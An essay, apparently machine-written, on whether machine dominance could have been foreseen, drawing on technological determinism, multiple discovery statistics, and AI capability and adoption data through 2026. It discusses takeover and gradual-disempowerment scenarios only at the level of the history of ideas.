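# Was machine dominance a foreseeable result of technological development?

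## Four separate claims: direction, destination, foresight and blame

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer in his twenties, published a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that one day "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants," and added that no truly philosophic person could doubt it. He was awed by the machinery of a steamship. Historians, economists and philosophers have since argued over whether technology follows its own course and where that course would end. The argument has become more pressing now that some machines can do intellectual work.

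Butler's sentence combines four claims that people tend to accept or reject together. The first, about direction, is that technology has a course of its own, which nobody in particular chose. (Economists of innovation use the term "natural trajectory" for a direction of improvement that seems to follow from the technology itself.) The second, about destination, is that this course ends in machine dominance. The third, about foresight, is that somebody could have worked this out before there was any artificial intelligence (AI) to look at. The fourth, about blame, is that people who knew, or should have known, where things were heading are responsible for what they did or failed to do. Butler himself asked about direction and destination in separate questions: "In what direction is it tending? What will be its upshot?"

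Each of these claims can be true without the next. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. It finds that both men present artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks) as the place where humanity was already going. That is a strong claim about direction, but Altman's destination is a world in which people do things that would have looked like magic to their grandparents, not one that machines run. The claim about destination could also be true without the claim about direction, since people might hand control to machines through a series of unforced decisions, even if technological development had no natural course.

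A destination may also be fixed but impossible to foresee. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes *Automata*, a 1929 story by S. Fowler Wright in which the machines' takeover is the inevitable next stage of evolution. In the story, people of the early twentieth century could no more have conceived of this takeover than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen a cathedral dome. The story proves nothing about the real course of technology, but it does show that an outcome can coherently be both inevitable and unforeseeable. If Wright's picture were true, his contemporaries would deserve little blame.

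The outcome may also be foreseeable but avoidable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology* in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. They can see clearly what lies beyond the door and still decide not to enter. Forecasts can also influence the outcomes they predict. A sound bank fails if enough depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect something similar of AGI, arguing that if it does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

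Foresight alone does not make a person blameworthy, and a person can be to blame without it. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse is not responsible for the darkness, because she did not cause it and could not have stopped it. An engineer who never checked a bridge may be at fault for its collapse even if he did not foresee it, because he should have. Philosophers call this requirement, that a person knew or should have known what an act might bring about, the epistemic condition on blame. Seeing a danger is also different from preventing it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) asks which warnings lead to concerted action and which ones people ignore.

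### What the terms mean

Machine dominance is a state in which machines have replaced people in deciding the largest matters, such as war and peace, what the law requires, and what an economy produces and for whom. It requires much more than machines that outperform people at tasks, since a chess program that beats every grandmaster still decides nothing outside the game.

Such a state could arrive abruptly or gradually. Jedlička contrasts older accounts of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems suddenly seize control, with a newer hypothesis called gradual disempowerment. In the newer account, machines replace human labor and judgment in one domain after another, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests, with no single day on which control changes hands. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely to unfold as its proponents describe, mainly because they imagine a society that slides toward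 disaster without meaningful opposition. Still, the hypothesis is a useful warning against defining dominance by who holds office, since people could keep every office and title while deciding less and less.

Technological determinism, in the strong form that Jedlička describes, holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes. The weak form accepts that society also influences technology, but holds that technology's own momentum matters more. Both forms make a claim about what drives technology and another about how it affects people, but neither specifies where technology leads. A strong determinist could expect machines to force everyone into leisure or drudgery while humans remain in charge.

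Foresight is different from foreseeability. A person had foresight if they actually expected the outcome for reasons that supported it, rather than by a lucky guess. An outcome was foreseeable if a reasonable person could have expected it from the evidence available at the time, whether or not anyone did. Foreseeability is hard to judge after the event because of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it is known.

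Predicting that something will happen is also different from predicting when or how. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological Singularity, a point at which accelerating progress transforms human life beyond recognition, was inevitable. Fisher and Severini report that he was surer of the event than of the process behind it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important." The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the Singularity in the mid-2040s and described its form, a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Kurzweil's forecast is riskier because it can be wrong about the date, the form or both. Vinge's claim that the Singularity will come, taken alone, could be confirmed someday, but it wouldn't be disproved if the Singularity failed to arrive by a particular year.

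The distinction also matters for blame, because someone who knows that harm will come, without knowing when or how, has reason to worry but very little information to act on.

### Where things stand in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, four years before Butler's letter. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. Williams's headline credits the mathematician, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths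 problem of all time* (2026) credits the machine.

Software tasks give a finer measure than famous theorems do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a large set of tasks and then has models attempt the same ones. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, however long the model itself takes. The horizon of the leading models has lately been doubling about every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

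METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

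People hand over less work to AI than the mathematics might suggest. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a study in which 28% of US employees said they use AI at least weekly. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common kinds of office work. A fifth of respondents said AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. But few said it does all or nearly all of a task. The share was 10% among people who design software or computer systems, and under 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

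Employers describe something similar in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which is based on interviews at 58 companies. It found few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, so the sample probably overrepresents firms that take AI seriously.

Epoch AI's survey found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, which bears more directly on control. The outputs may have been good, or the workers may not have read them carefully, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. People who accept most of what a machine produces still have the right to refuse it, but they may lose the habit of doing so.

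People and their institutions still have formal control over the largest decisions. Legislatures pass the laws, and boards and executives run the companies. According to Jedlička, a small group of corporations controls leading AI research, backed by financial institutions and government agencies. This concentrates power among people, not machines. But formal control can be weak. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes organizations in health care, policing and finance that already deploy AI with little democratic oversight, as if its arrival were inevitable rather than a political choice.

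People who hold power may also choose not to use it because they believe they can't change the outcome. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in which industry witnesses frequently described AI as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal took up the idea and argued that attempts to pause or curb the technology were unfeasible. He still had his vote, but he had come to believe that it could not do much.

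### Why only half of the old forecasts have a score

To score a forecast, one needs something to measure and, usually, a date by which to measure it. Fisher and Severini give the example of the forecaster Theodore Modis, who in 2005 fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet. He expected use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional, but because he gave one, anyone can measure how far it missed.

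Capability forecasts can increasingly be scored this way. A computer can verify a proof, and a forecast time horizon can be compared with the measured one, but horizons need careful interpretation. Fithian, working with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that a jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts of the pace of progress can therefore be scored more reliably than forecasts of the exact level on a given day.

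Machine dominance has not happened, but most people who predicted it gave no date. Butler called the outcome "simply a question of time," so its absence in 2026 barely counts against him. Testing the gradual version of the hypothesis would require an agreed measure of who decides the largest matters, and none exists. Machines can now prove theorems, which supports those who expected very capable machines but leaves open whether anyone was right to expect machines to be in charge.

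They are not irrelevant to it, however. If dominance requires capable machines, then the arrival of such machines ought to raise its probability, by a simple rule:

P(dominance | capability) = P(dominance) / P(capability)

Suppose an observer in 1863 gave capable machines a 10% chance and machine dominance a 1% chance. If today's machines count as capable, the same observer should now put dominance at 10%. That is a tenfold rise, but it still leaves a 90% chance that people stay in charge. The new estimate depends entirely on the ratio between the original two, which reflects the observer's view of how often capable machines end up in control. Correctly predicting that capable machines would be built gives no basis for choosing that ratio.

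### The main camps

Fisher and Severini sort the participants in the AI debate into "transformationalists," who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics," who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak variant, depending on how much certainty its members claim:

- Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, hold that a radical transformation is inevitable.
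- Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it likely, provided that present trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible.
- Weak skeptics, such as Modis, accept long-range forecasting but dispute the rate of growth or the shape of the curve.
- Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, or think that nearer ones deserve priority.

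The classification dates from January 2025, and AI capabilities have advanced considerably since. That progress has weakened some skeptical arguments more than others. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini place near the strong skeptics, argued that AI trained on human behavior would not outdo people where there is no good information about the desired outcome. His argument does not cover the Riemann proof, because a proof checker provides that information, and METR's results on judgment give his argument some support.

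The camps also disagree about transformation, a broader idea than dominance. A person can expect upheaval without expecting machines to rule. Fisher and Severini set aside whether the change would be good or bad. Kurzweil expects transformation as strongly as anyone, but the fusion of humans and machines he predicts would make it hard to say which was in charge.

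## The view that technology follows a fixed course

Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil draw on an older idea that inventions arrive in an order nobody chose, so any society that keeps inventing will eventually build certain machines. If the idea is right, someone could in principle have predicted capable machines long before anyone built them, but it does not imply that those machines would end up in charge. Its defenders disagree about whether the order of inventions is fixed or only the eventual result, and the boldest have predicted when that result will arrive.

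### Why inventions might come in order

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. This led him to ask whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a certain kind of society. He answered yes to the first question. The steam-mill follows the hand-mill, he thought, because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance." He argued that a society has to master steam before it can move on to hydroelectric power, and live through the age of electricity before it reaches nuclear power.

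Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence and admitted that they fell well short of proof. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that inventors work along a common frontier of knowledge. Technology rarely skips stages; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Many scientists would also be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, which would be odd if inventions came at random.

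Heilbroner then gave two reasons why technologies should appear in a particular order. One is that people can't apply knowledge they don't have. The other is that knowledge isn't enough, so someone can think of a machine generations before anyone can make it work. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful steam engine needed large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to adapt to the new machine, which takes specialized firms, and those take accumulated capital. Heilbroner's example of a machine designed too early is the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage failed to complete in the nineteenth century.

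Ten years later the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described the same orderliness at the level of individual designs. In a 1977 article, *In Search of Useful Theory of Innovation*, they called the paths that engineers follow from one design to the next "natural trajectories." One of their examples was the DC-3, a 1930s airliner with a metal skin, low wings and piston engines. For about two decades afterward, designers mostly made that kind of plane larger and more efficient. Nelson and Winter thought that many industries followed two trajectories at once, toward larger scale and toward mechanizing operations that people had done by hand. The second comes close to what Butler saw around him, but it concerns tasks, and a factory that has mechanized every operation may still have an owner who decides what to make. Trajectories also end, as the DC-3's did when airlines switched to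 jets.

Bostrom's version fixes much less. His technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It leaves open the order and the date, and also the design, since a capability is something like flight and not a particular airplane. This makes the conjecture easier to believe than Heilbroner's single avenue, but also harder to refute, because nobody can show that people will never obtain a missing capability. The conjecture also doesn't predict machine dominance. It covers only capabilities, such as a machine's ability to do any intellectual task, whereas machines deciding the largest matters would be an arrangement between machines and people.

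### Extending the curve

Other writers have extrapolated from past progress. The American historian Henry Adams was an early example. As Fisher and Severini recount, he began with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, turned it into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later applied the law to thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a moving body. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

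The arithmetic behind Adams's date of 2025 doesn't hold up, though the date looks uncanny now. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he supposed that each phase of history lasts for the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about 4, so that thought would reach its limit in 1921. He got 2025 only by extending the mechanical phase by a hundred years. The square root of a length of time also depends on the unit. If Adams had counted in centuries, his three-century mechanical phase would have led to an electrical phase of 1.7 centuries, lasting until about 2073. He was right that technology was accelerating, but his date depended on the arbitrary choice to count in years.

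Kurzweil's version is more careful because it allows for individual technologies reaching their limits. He argues that any single technology follows an S-curve like the one Modis fitted to the internet. As the curve flattens, a new technology takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and improves faster because it builds on what came before. Together, the S-curves add up to steady exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. This is a good answer to the objection that a particular technique is reaching its ceiling, because on this view that should happen shortly before the next technique arrives.

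The argument's weak point is its reliance on a next technique, because past replacements don't show that another one exists or that anyone will pay to develop it. Kurzweil fills this gap by extending his law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. According to Fisher and Severini, many critics regard this as closer to religion than to science. A smooth exponential also doesn't single out any year, because a quantity that keeps doubling at regular intervals gets very large but never becomes infinite. To get from his curve to the mid-2040s, Kurzweil needs a separate judgment about how much computing it takes to outstrip human brains, and that judgment can be wrong even if the curve is right.

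### From a tree of inventions to full automation

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the most forceful recent statement of the view. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it will still reach the valley floor. The three have a stake in being believed, because they founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they end with an invitation to engineers who want to speed up what they consider inevitable.

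People who hold this view argue that each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody could grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before anyone could generate it. They conclude that inventions form a tree that people discover rather than design.

This much is hard to dispute, but it yields less order than it seems to. Suppose that invention A has to come before B, and that C depends on neither. Three sequences are then possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. With two unconnected chains of five inventions each, 252 sequences respect every prerequisite. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize founders, makes the point with computer security. Defensive tools had to wait for computer networks, but nothing in principle requires tools for attacking networks to come before tools for defending them. (Drago runs a rival sort of AI company, so he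 has a stake too.)

Barnett and colleagues also need incentives to get from the tree to a single rough order. If people everywhere want the same things, they'll tend to develop the same branches first. That is plausible, but incentives vary from place to place. Heilbroner mentions the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed in both for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labor was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner still believed in the sequence, but he accepted that society affects where and how soon people apply a technology.

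The next claim in the argument is that inventions are made soon after they become possible. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenues that the computing power needed for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Some broader evidence comes from Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology. For each of a long list of major inventions since 1800, he asked the AI model Claude for the earliest date at which the invention was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward. (Roughly) Daily, a blog that reprints much of his analysis, gives the results for 166 inventions. Of these, 64% were made within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% within 50 years of the earliest straightforward date. The delays have also become shorter. Of the 60 inventions made after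 1900, three quarters came within ten years of the straightforward date. But 30 of the 166 came more than a century after they became plausible, and eight of them more than a thousand years after.

Potter describes these figures as an AI's best guess, and they may understate the waits for two reasons. First, the AI's estimate of when the safety pin became feasible, for example, may be biased toward the date somebody invented it. Second, the list includes only things that somebody eventually invented. It would omit a useful device that people could have built in 1850 but still haven't thought of, even though its wait would be among the longest.

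Barnett and colleagues add that isolated societies converge on the same technologies, a claim examined below. The last step in their argument concerns competition. A country can give up nuclear power with little loss, they argue, because coal and gas will also heat its homes. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and states built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Early in the nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The machinery and encryption cases are good evidence that a useful technology spreads once it exists, but weaker evidence that it was bound to exist, because both technologies had already been invented. The next section considers whether people have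 ever refused a technology that gave a large advantage.

Barnett and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They argue that machines can in principle do any task. A tool that helps a person clean a room still needs a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Systems that replace workers will therefore outcompete systems that assist them, and any country that declines to use them will fall behind. If every step is sound, machines will end up doing all the work in the economy, but Barnett and colleagues don't argue that machines would then decide what the work is for.

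### How common is multiple discovery?

Nearly everyone who defends a fixed course relies on multiple discovery, in which several people independently invent the same thing. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines running history again to see whether the same inventions come up in the same order. Nobody can do that, so he looks for substitutes. One is the large number of independent inventions, since each independent inventor is a little like a second run of history.

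In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz), natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers went to the US patent office on the same day in 1876). Kelly's *Convergence* (2010) reports that they found at least six men who claimed to have put electric power on a railroad. Given the railroad and the electric motor, they asked, was the electric railroad not inevitable? AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a short summary of their article, also lists the conclusion that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, but "unknowable in advance." If that is right, multiple discovery is evidence that technology follows a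 fixed course, but not that people can foresee that course.

Robert Merton, the sociologist of science, took the argument further in 1961. He proposed that *all* scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones that need special explanation are the "singletons," which only one person ever made. The blog *Classics in Historiography of Science* mentions one of his best examples, the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people made again after his death. If he had published, those people would have read his work and turned to something else, and the discoveries would look like singletons today. A list of known multiples may therefore be too short.

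Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also stated that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition depends on what a society cares about and funds, so the inevitability Merton describes depends partly on choice.

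Later writers have doubted whether the multiples on such lists are the same invention. Barnett and colleagues call Gray's telephone design almost identical to Bell's. David Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, also treats the case as a genuine simultaneous invention, but he shows that the electromagnet in Gray's receiver moved a diaphragm, while the one in Bell's moved a metal reed. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, thinks that most supposed multiples fail on closer inspection. Newton's calculus was so much clumsier than Leibniz's that it held back English mathematics for over a century. The various steam turbines worked so differently that calling them one invention means very little. Some cases aren't independent either. Two Englishmen are credited with the achromatic lens, which removes colored fringes from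 an image, but the second had learned that the first had succeeded.

Ogburn and Thomas knew about this problem. They put question marks beside doubtful names, and they left out the circulation of the blood because the two claimants had contributed such different things. How much the objection matters depends on how similar the discoveries need to be. Without Newton the world would still have had calculus, though with Leibniz's methods and notation. That degree of similarity is enough for someone predicting only that machines will one day do intellectual work, but not for someone predicting what the machines will be like or how easily people will be able to control them.

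A list also can't show how common independent discovery is, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person or team made. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, from which Clancy infers a rate of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a common database before they publish, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The rate is far lower for US patents. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, while handling millions of successful applications, so at most about 0.02% of those applications involved simultaneous invention.

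Potter got a very different answer for major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), which examined about 190 made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, he found several people who had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases, or 38% of the total, more than one person succeeded or came close. More than 30 people had tried to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland before Cyrus McCormick ran his in 1831. Multiple efforts were about as common early in the period as late.

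### What a rate of multiples implies about missed ideas

These numbers look contradictory, but a small model helps to reconcile them. Call an idea ripe if people have everything they need to find it. Suppose that finders turn up independently of one another, with an average of λ finders per ripe idea. The chance that exactly *k* people find a given idea then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

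If each idea has one finder on average, the chance that nobody finds a given idea is e^(−1), or about 37%. The chance that exactly one person finds it is also about 37%, and the chance that two or more do is about 26%. A historian sees only the 63 in every 100 ideas that somebody found, and 26 of those 63 were found by more than one person. She could therefore document many real simultaneous discoveries even if more than a third of the ideas ripe for discovery had never been found.

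The picture changes quickly as the average rises:

| Average finders per idea | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples among found ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

Clancy's 2 to 3% for ordinary papers roughly matches the first row, where nearly every idea depends on the one person who has it. Potter's 38% for famous inventions roughly fits an average of 0.9, just short of the second row. The true averages are probably higher than the multiples suggest, because news of a discovery stops other people from looking. The model also gives every idea the same average, which can't be right.

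Clancy presents evidence that important discoveries are more likely to have several independent discoverers. Proteins with several discoverers went on to attract 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. The protein group that attracted the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical one. Researchers crowd around problems that look important, so others could make a discovery if one of them didn't. Clancy concludes that the broad course of science and technology is robust, but the details are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody sees until afterward, because few people are looking for them. A machine that can do intellectual work isn't one of these, because people could see very early that it would matter, even when they had no idea how to build one.

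Simonton draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. If the times made a discovery inevitable, he argues, then discoveries with many independent finders should be the most common kind. In fact, discoveries with two finders far outnumber those with three, and discoveries with only one outnumber all the rest combined. He adds that the numbers fit a Poisson distribution, which suits rare accidents such as deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army, and he declares social determinism "dead and buried." He is right that the usual lists don't show that each discovery was bound to happen when it did. But a Poisson distribution can also fit discoveries that are nearly certain. If ideas had five finders each on average, chance would still determine who found them, but fewer than one idea in a hundred would be missed.

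An idea that nobody finds this year can still be found next year, so the chance that someone has found it grows over time. Clancy calculates this chance for an idea with a fixed probability of discovery each year. At 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has found it after 20 years is still between 54% and 67%. After a century, on the same assumptions, it is between 5% and 13%. At 10% a year, which he thinks possible for important ideas, it falls to 12% after 20 years and almost to zero after 50. If people keep looking, eventual discovery can therefore be close to certain while its date remains uncertain by decades.

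### Isolated societies and the wheel

Isolated societies are a better test of whether technology follows a fixed course than independent inventors in the same century, who read many of the same books. Barnett and colleagues compare Spain with the Aztec empire. The two populations had been cut off from each other for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached the empire in 1519, yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities laid out on grids, dyed cotton cloth, the number zero, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

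The comparison is striking, but its similarities were chosen after the fact, and it leaves out the differences. Drago points out some of these. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed the state, one of the supposedly universal inventions, because people there had other ways to coordinate. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

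More recent separations also suggest that scientific communities drift apart when they can't read each other's work. When the First World War split international science in two, Clancy reports, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike with every year of war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet colleague was able to help. But American mathematics as a whole doesn't seem to have changed dramatically when the Soviet work became available, which fits the view that the main course of development is robust and only its branches are accidental.

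The wheel is the best-known problem for the convergence claim. Barnett and colleagues include it among the things that distant civilizations each came to have. Drago answers that the peoples of Mesoamerica, the region that is now Mexico and northern Central America, knew the wheel but used it only on small figures that he calls children's toys. They had no carts or potter's wheels, although they had roads that carts could have used. The Maya built raised limestone causeways, one of which runs almost straight for over sixty miles.

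The usual explanation for the missing carts is that there were no suitable animals to pull them. Drago rejects this because people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The wheelbarrow is the better point. Llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometers from the wheeled figures, so no society is known to have had both the animal and the wheel and chosen not to combine them. Drago relies on a popular blog for the archaeology, but the basic facts about the figures and the missing carts are well established.

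Mesoamericans almost certainly thought of the wheel by themselves, which supports the case for independent invention, but they didn't put it to work, so a useful technology isn't always adopted as soon as it is available. Heilbroner had already allowed for this when he used Hero's steam toy to distinguish between discovering a machine and applying it as a technology. He also noted that cheap or enslaved labor tends to discourage machinery, and Aztec society relied on human porters.

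A defender of the fixed course can reply that Mesoamericans never decided against the cart, as far as anyone knows, and might have built one given another thousand years without the Spanish conquest. Drago responds that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say of any missing technology that it would have come later. Wheels are common in Mexico City today because they came from Europe, which is evidence that technology spreads, not that every society would have invented the wheel.

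Drago's argument is stronger if the claim is about each society separately, but the reply is stronger for the world as a whole. If one society adopts the cart and gains an advantage from it, the others will encounter it through trade or invasion, whatever they would have done alone. Modern AI developers work in a single connected world, where one success is enough. However, a prediction only that a technology will arrive "eventually" would have allowed the wheel to arrive several thousand years late, and nobody can plan around a forecast that imprecise.

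### Order and arrival, form and date

The evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order is strongest where one invention needs another, because the prerequisites are physical. No society could have had computers before it could make reliable switches. The evidence is also fairly strong that capabilities many people want and can see the value of will eventually arrive, provided that research continues. Clancy reaches much the same view in his longer essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. He suspects that major technological paradigms will tend to show up one way or another, but thinks people can probably have a large effect on timing, sequence and details. He seems to differ from Heilbroner on sequence. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because prerequisites settle the order within a chain of inventions, but a society can still decide which chain to work on first.

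The case is much weaker for the form a technology takes. Heilbroner himself quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying. He cites it to show that inventions come in clusters, but it also shows that how a need will be met can remain open even when it is nearly certain to be met. The case is weaker still for dates. Adams's came from a choice of units, and even on Clancy's favorable assumptions an important idea may arrive decades early or late.

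An observer who accepted all this in 1863 would have had decent grounds to expect very capable machines eventually, but poor grounds to say what kind or when. Predicting who would be in charge would have required other evidence. Heilbroner thought that technology shapes society through the skills and supervision that production requires, but he called his position a "soft determinism" and did not extend it to politics. He wrote that even someone who knew what technology would look like in fifty years might be unable to describe the political character of the society that used it. He was confident that the computer would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat," but could not say whether they would work under capitalism or communism.

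## The view that the course depends on choices

Heilbroner left the politics of the future open, but he believed that technology advances along a single path. Many sociologists and historians of technology disagree. They accept that lenses have to come before telescopes, but argue that such prerequisites allow more than one path, and that people choose among the paths even when they don't notice they are choosing. On this view, people cause the steady trends that make technology seem to follow its own course, and could change them. If that is right, nobody in 1863 could have worked out the future by studying machines alone, because it depended partly on decisions people had not yet made.

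### Trends that continue because people expect them to

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie worries that readers confuse two meanings of "natural" in Nelson and Winter's phrase "natural trajectory." The word can describe what people do as a matter of course, as when engineers try to improve last year's design. It can also describe what nature produces, such as the path of a thrown stone once only physical forces act on it. MacKenzie agrees that technology shows persistent trends, but argues that they persist partly because engineers and investors believe they will.

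MacKenzie's example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the business broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert advised the designer that better chips would make it about four times as fast. He got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once.

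The shared forecast also limited what designers attempted. They could have tried to build the fastest machine possible, but a more ambitious target meant more technical risk and a higher price, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. Managers and financiers used the expected rate to judge which plans were realistic. Actual speeds therefore stayed close to the forecast.

Moore's law is the most famous trend of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. Manufacturers eventually began to plan around the trend. A firm that expects its rivals to double the density of their chips has to aim for the same, so it pays for the research, and when enough firms do this, the density doubles. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore's view that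 his law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress."

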